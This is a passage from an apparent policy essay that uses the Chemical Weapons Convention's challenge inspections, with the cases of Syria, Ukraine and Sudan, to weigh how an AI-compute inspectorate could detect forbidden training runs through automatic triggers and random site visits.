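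Governments tend not to use this right when a great power backs the suspected violator, though Andersson Sundén and colleagues state this as a general pattern without counting cases. The chemical weapons inspectorate has prepared for challenge inspections for more than two decades. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) cites a request from the convention's first review conference to maintain a high standard of readiness.

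Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a weapons program, which most observers thought the OPCW had verified as eliminated by 2016. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, investigations later proved that Syria had broken the convention and had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. Inspectors had verified the destruction of what Syria declared, but this could not show that Syria had declared everything. Members tried for a decade to bring Syria, which had Russia's backing, into compliance and failed. The situation changed only in 2025, when a new government promised to cooperate.

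After a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States and its allies launched airstrikes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

More recent cases followed other routes. In July 2025 Ukraine asked the OPCW's governing body to investigate Russia's alleged use of banned munitions against its forces, according to a Reuters report in a news digest from IDSA (2025), an Indian defence research institute. The United States (2025) told the same body that the OPCW had repeatedly confirmed chemical agents in munitions from the front lines in Ukraine. That evidence was available without access to any site in Russia. A forbidden training run would leave most of its evidence inside the host's data centers, so an AI inspectorate could seldom work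 around a refusal in this way. The United States also said it had determined that Sudan used chemical weapons, and it welcomed a committee that Sudan had set up to investigate the charge, which left the first inquiry to the accused government.

Challenge inspections may still be useful despite these cases. The possibility of one may have deterred violations that nobody knows about, and governments may have had other reasons for their choices. But requesting one is risky for the accuser. If a government is 70% sure that another is cheating at a particular site, and an inspection would detect the violation half the time, the accuser has a 35% chance of proving its case. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser should still think there is a 54% chance of cheating, but the accused can claim that the inspection cleared it.

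With the automatic triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose, no one would have to make an accusation. An inspectorate could also add undeclared buildings with heavy power use to its lottery. If the lottery produced most visits to such buildings and only a few followed a tip, a host could not easily tell which visits reflected a suspicion, and would find it harder to present a refusal as a response to an insult. The random visits would rarely find anything, so the inspectorate would be giving up search time to make the few visits based on tips easier for the host to accept.
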